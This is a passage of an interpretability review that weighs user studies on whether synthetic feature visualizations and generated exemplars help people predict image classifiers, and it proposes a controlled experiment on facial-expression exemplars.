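Supporters of synthesis claim that it separates what causes a response from what merely accompanies the cause, such as the grass around a lawn mower. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this claim with 323 crowdworkers in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, covering a different area of each with a grey or coloured square. They placed one square where it lowered the activation as much as possible, and the other where it lowered it as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

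| What participants saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Synthetic images | about 67% |
| Photographs, blurred photographs or a mixture | 66–67% |
| No examples | 60% |
| Rule: keep the main object visible | 63% |
| Rule: cover the area with less contrast | 63% |
| Guessing | 50% |

Synthetic images helped a little, but no more than photographs did. Two simple rules that don't use the examples scored within about four points of people who saw synthetic images. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only one to six points higher than the crowdworkers, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

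If the synthetic images isolated causes as well as their supporters claim, they should have shown some advantage in this experiment, although a fixed-size square removes features crudely and a finer edit might have favoured them. Like the previous experiment, this one tested gradient-made images of internal units, so it weakens the argument for synthesis but doesn't directly test exemplars from a generator.

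### People expect the model to agree with them

In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021), Yang, Vong and colleagues asked 631 people to predict the decisions of a classifier, a version of ResNet-50. Each participant saw 150 photographs and chose which of two classes the classifier had assigned to each. The classifier was right about 50 of the photographs and wrong about 100. For the 100 errors, the options were the true class and the classifier's answer.

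Some participants also saw four training images, two from each class. Bayesian Teaching selects these with the help of a second model that stands in for the learner. It favours examples according to

P(examples | image, label) ∝ f(label | image, examples)

where the label is the classifier's decision and f is the probability that the stand-in, having seen only those examples, makes the same decision. The researchers called a set helpful if f was above 0.8.

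| Correct predictions | No explanation | Helpful examples and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| When the classifier was right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| When it was wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| Overall | 49.8% | 55.0% |

Without explanations, people mostly predicted that the model would choose the same label they would. The explanations made them more willing to expect an error, but also made their predictions somewhat less accurate when the model was right.

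The overall gain depends on the unusual mix of correctly and incorrectly classified photographs. If the classifier had been right 80% of the time and people had predicted as well as in the table, the explanations would have lowered people's overall accuracy from about 75% to 72%. The explanations raise overall accuracy only if the classifier is wrong on more than about 36% of the photographs.

Heat maps improved people's predictions more than examples did. Across all conditions, heat maps improved predictions when the classifier was wrong, while examples made no significant difference. Helpful examples led to better predictions than randomly chosen ones, but reliably only when the classifier was right.

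For exemplars, this suggests that a neutral face labelled "happy" will change more of readers' predictions than a broad smile, which they already expect the model to label "happy". Bayesian Teaching could also be used to pick, from a hundred generated exemplars, the few that best help a stand-in learner predict the model. This would avoid the need for training images, although the stand-in still has to resemble a human learner.

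### Newer studies of generated examples

In *ProDG* (2026), Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues explain a classifier with generated pictures and no dataset. Their method adjusts the numerical form of a text prompt until an image generator draws pictures that activate one chosen channel inside the network and few others. In one part of their user study, participants saw a photograph with two sets of pictures, one from classes that strongly activated the network and one from random classes. They picked the first set 73% of the time on ImageNet photographs, compared with 57% and 59% for two methods that use crops of real images.

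This result is encouraging for generated pictures, but participants could have succeeded by matching the animals or objects they saw, without predicting a decision. The method also needs the classifier's weights.

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts synthetic images so that their activations resemble those of real photographs. In its user study, 58 participants rated how well images matched a class name and described other images in their own words. The new images did much better than older ones, but an image that accurately showed a classifier's mistake would do badly on this measure. Neither this study nor the user study by Carnemolla and colleagues asked participants to make predictions.

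Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with tasks that people can't solve by elimination. People clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected a feature to respond, or described the feature in words. For all six networks, the typical click did better than chance. However, participants saw a synthetic image, nine photographs and heat maps together, so the results don't show how much the synthetic image contributed.

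Confidence was a poor guide to understanding. People felt surest about the features of a network called DINOv2, although it came last in the clicking task and people agreed least about what its features were. In the skin-lesion survey, too, confidence rose most for a wrong label. Within a single experiment, though, confidence can still be somewhat informative. In *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), participants' average confidence on a four-point scale was 2.95 for correct answers and 2.32 for incorrect ones.

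### When generated examples are still worth making

The experiments support using photographs when suitable ones are available. Borycki and colleagues point out that they often aren't in fields such as healthcare and finance. An outsider can sometimes collect other photographs and rank them by the model's scores, but this can take more calls to the model than generating exemplars. Ranking 50,000 photographs takes 50,000 calls, while generating ten exemplars for one class takes about 2,600 at the rate of the facial-expression experiments. Ranking takes fewer calls when there are more than about 19 classes, because the same calls serve every class. For medical scans, the main difficulty is obtaining the images.

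Real examples also can't show behaviour that doesn't occur in the collection, such as the confident errors that Booth and colleagues found in generated scenes but not in test images. An experiment that tests people only on photographs doesn't measure the benefit of finding such errors.

This makes synthesis better suited to finding flaws than to certifying that there are none. A person can find a flaw by noticing one odd exemplar and confirming with edits that the odd feature matters, without being able to predict the model in general. They are still likely to miss flaws, since people often failed to identify planted triggers. Geirhos and colleagues similarly recommend using visualisations to explore a model but not to confirm a claim about it, and advise combining them with real examples.

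A certificate is a claim about inputs that nobody has looked at. A hundred harmless exemplars can't support it, because of the theorem and because the provider may treat generated inputs differently from real ones. A regulator who wants to know whether a hiring model gives applicants lower scores for being women should take a large random sample of real applications and compare the model's scores on them with its scores on copies edited to change the applicant's gender.

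### An experiment on class-wide exemplars

None of these studies tested whether class-wide exemplars from a black-box search help people predict the classifier. The facial-expression classifier of Barbalau and colleagues would be a good subject, because it is wrong about a third of its test photographs. The experiment would need four groups of people:

- one that sees no examples
- one that sees three generated exemplars for each of the seven emotions
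- one that sees the three real photographs with the highest score for each emotion
- one that sees generated exemplars for another classifier, with similar accuracy but different mistakes

The last group is the most important control. If its exemplars help as much as the right ones, people are learning what surprised faces look like rather than how this classifier behaves.

Participants would first predict the classifier's answers for 20 photographs without seeing examples, much as *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) compares predictions with and without explanations. They would then see their group's examples and predict its answers for 60 more photographs, half of which the classifier gets wrong. Each time, they would choose between the classifier's answer and one alternative, which would be the true label if the classifier is wrong and its second choice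 if it is right. Guessing or always picking the true label would score 50%.

*ConSim* (2025) describes a similar procedure with an extra phase, in which people see sample inputs with the model's predictions. I would leave that phase out, because people might learn from those samples instead of the exemplars. The score should be how often people's predictions match the classifier's, as in *Keeping Parts Honest*, and researchers should report it separately for the classifier's correct and incorrect decisions.

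If people's underlying ability varies with a standard deviation of 5 points, 70 people per group would give about an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference on the classifier's errors. At the $2.95 that Colin and colleagues paid each participant, 280 people would cost about $830. Replacing them with language models would be cheaper, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that the models can bypass the explanations. The researchers should run the search many times and give participants different exemplars, chosen at random from those that reach the target, so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky set.

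In a second task, participants could see two copies of a photograph, one with the mouth covered and one with the eyes covered, and predict which gets the higher score. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) used a similar design for class outputs, with 191 participants, 19 classes and three networks. The test should also include faces unlike the training data, such as cartoons or people in masks, because synthesis is claimed to have an advantage there. Real photographs might well help participants more than synthesized exemplars on ordinary faces but less on these.
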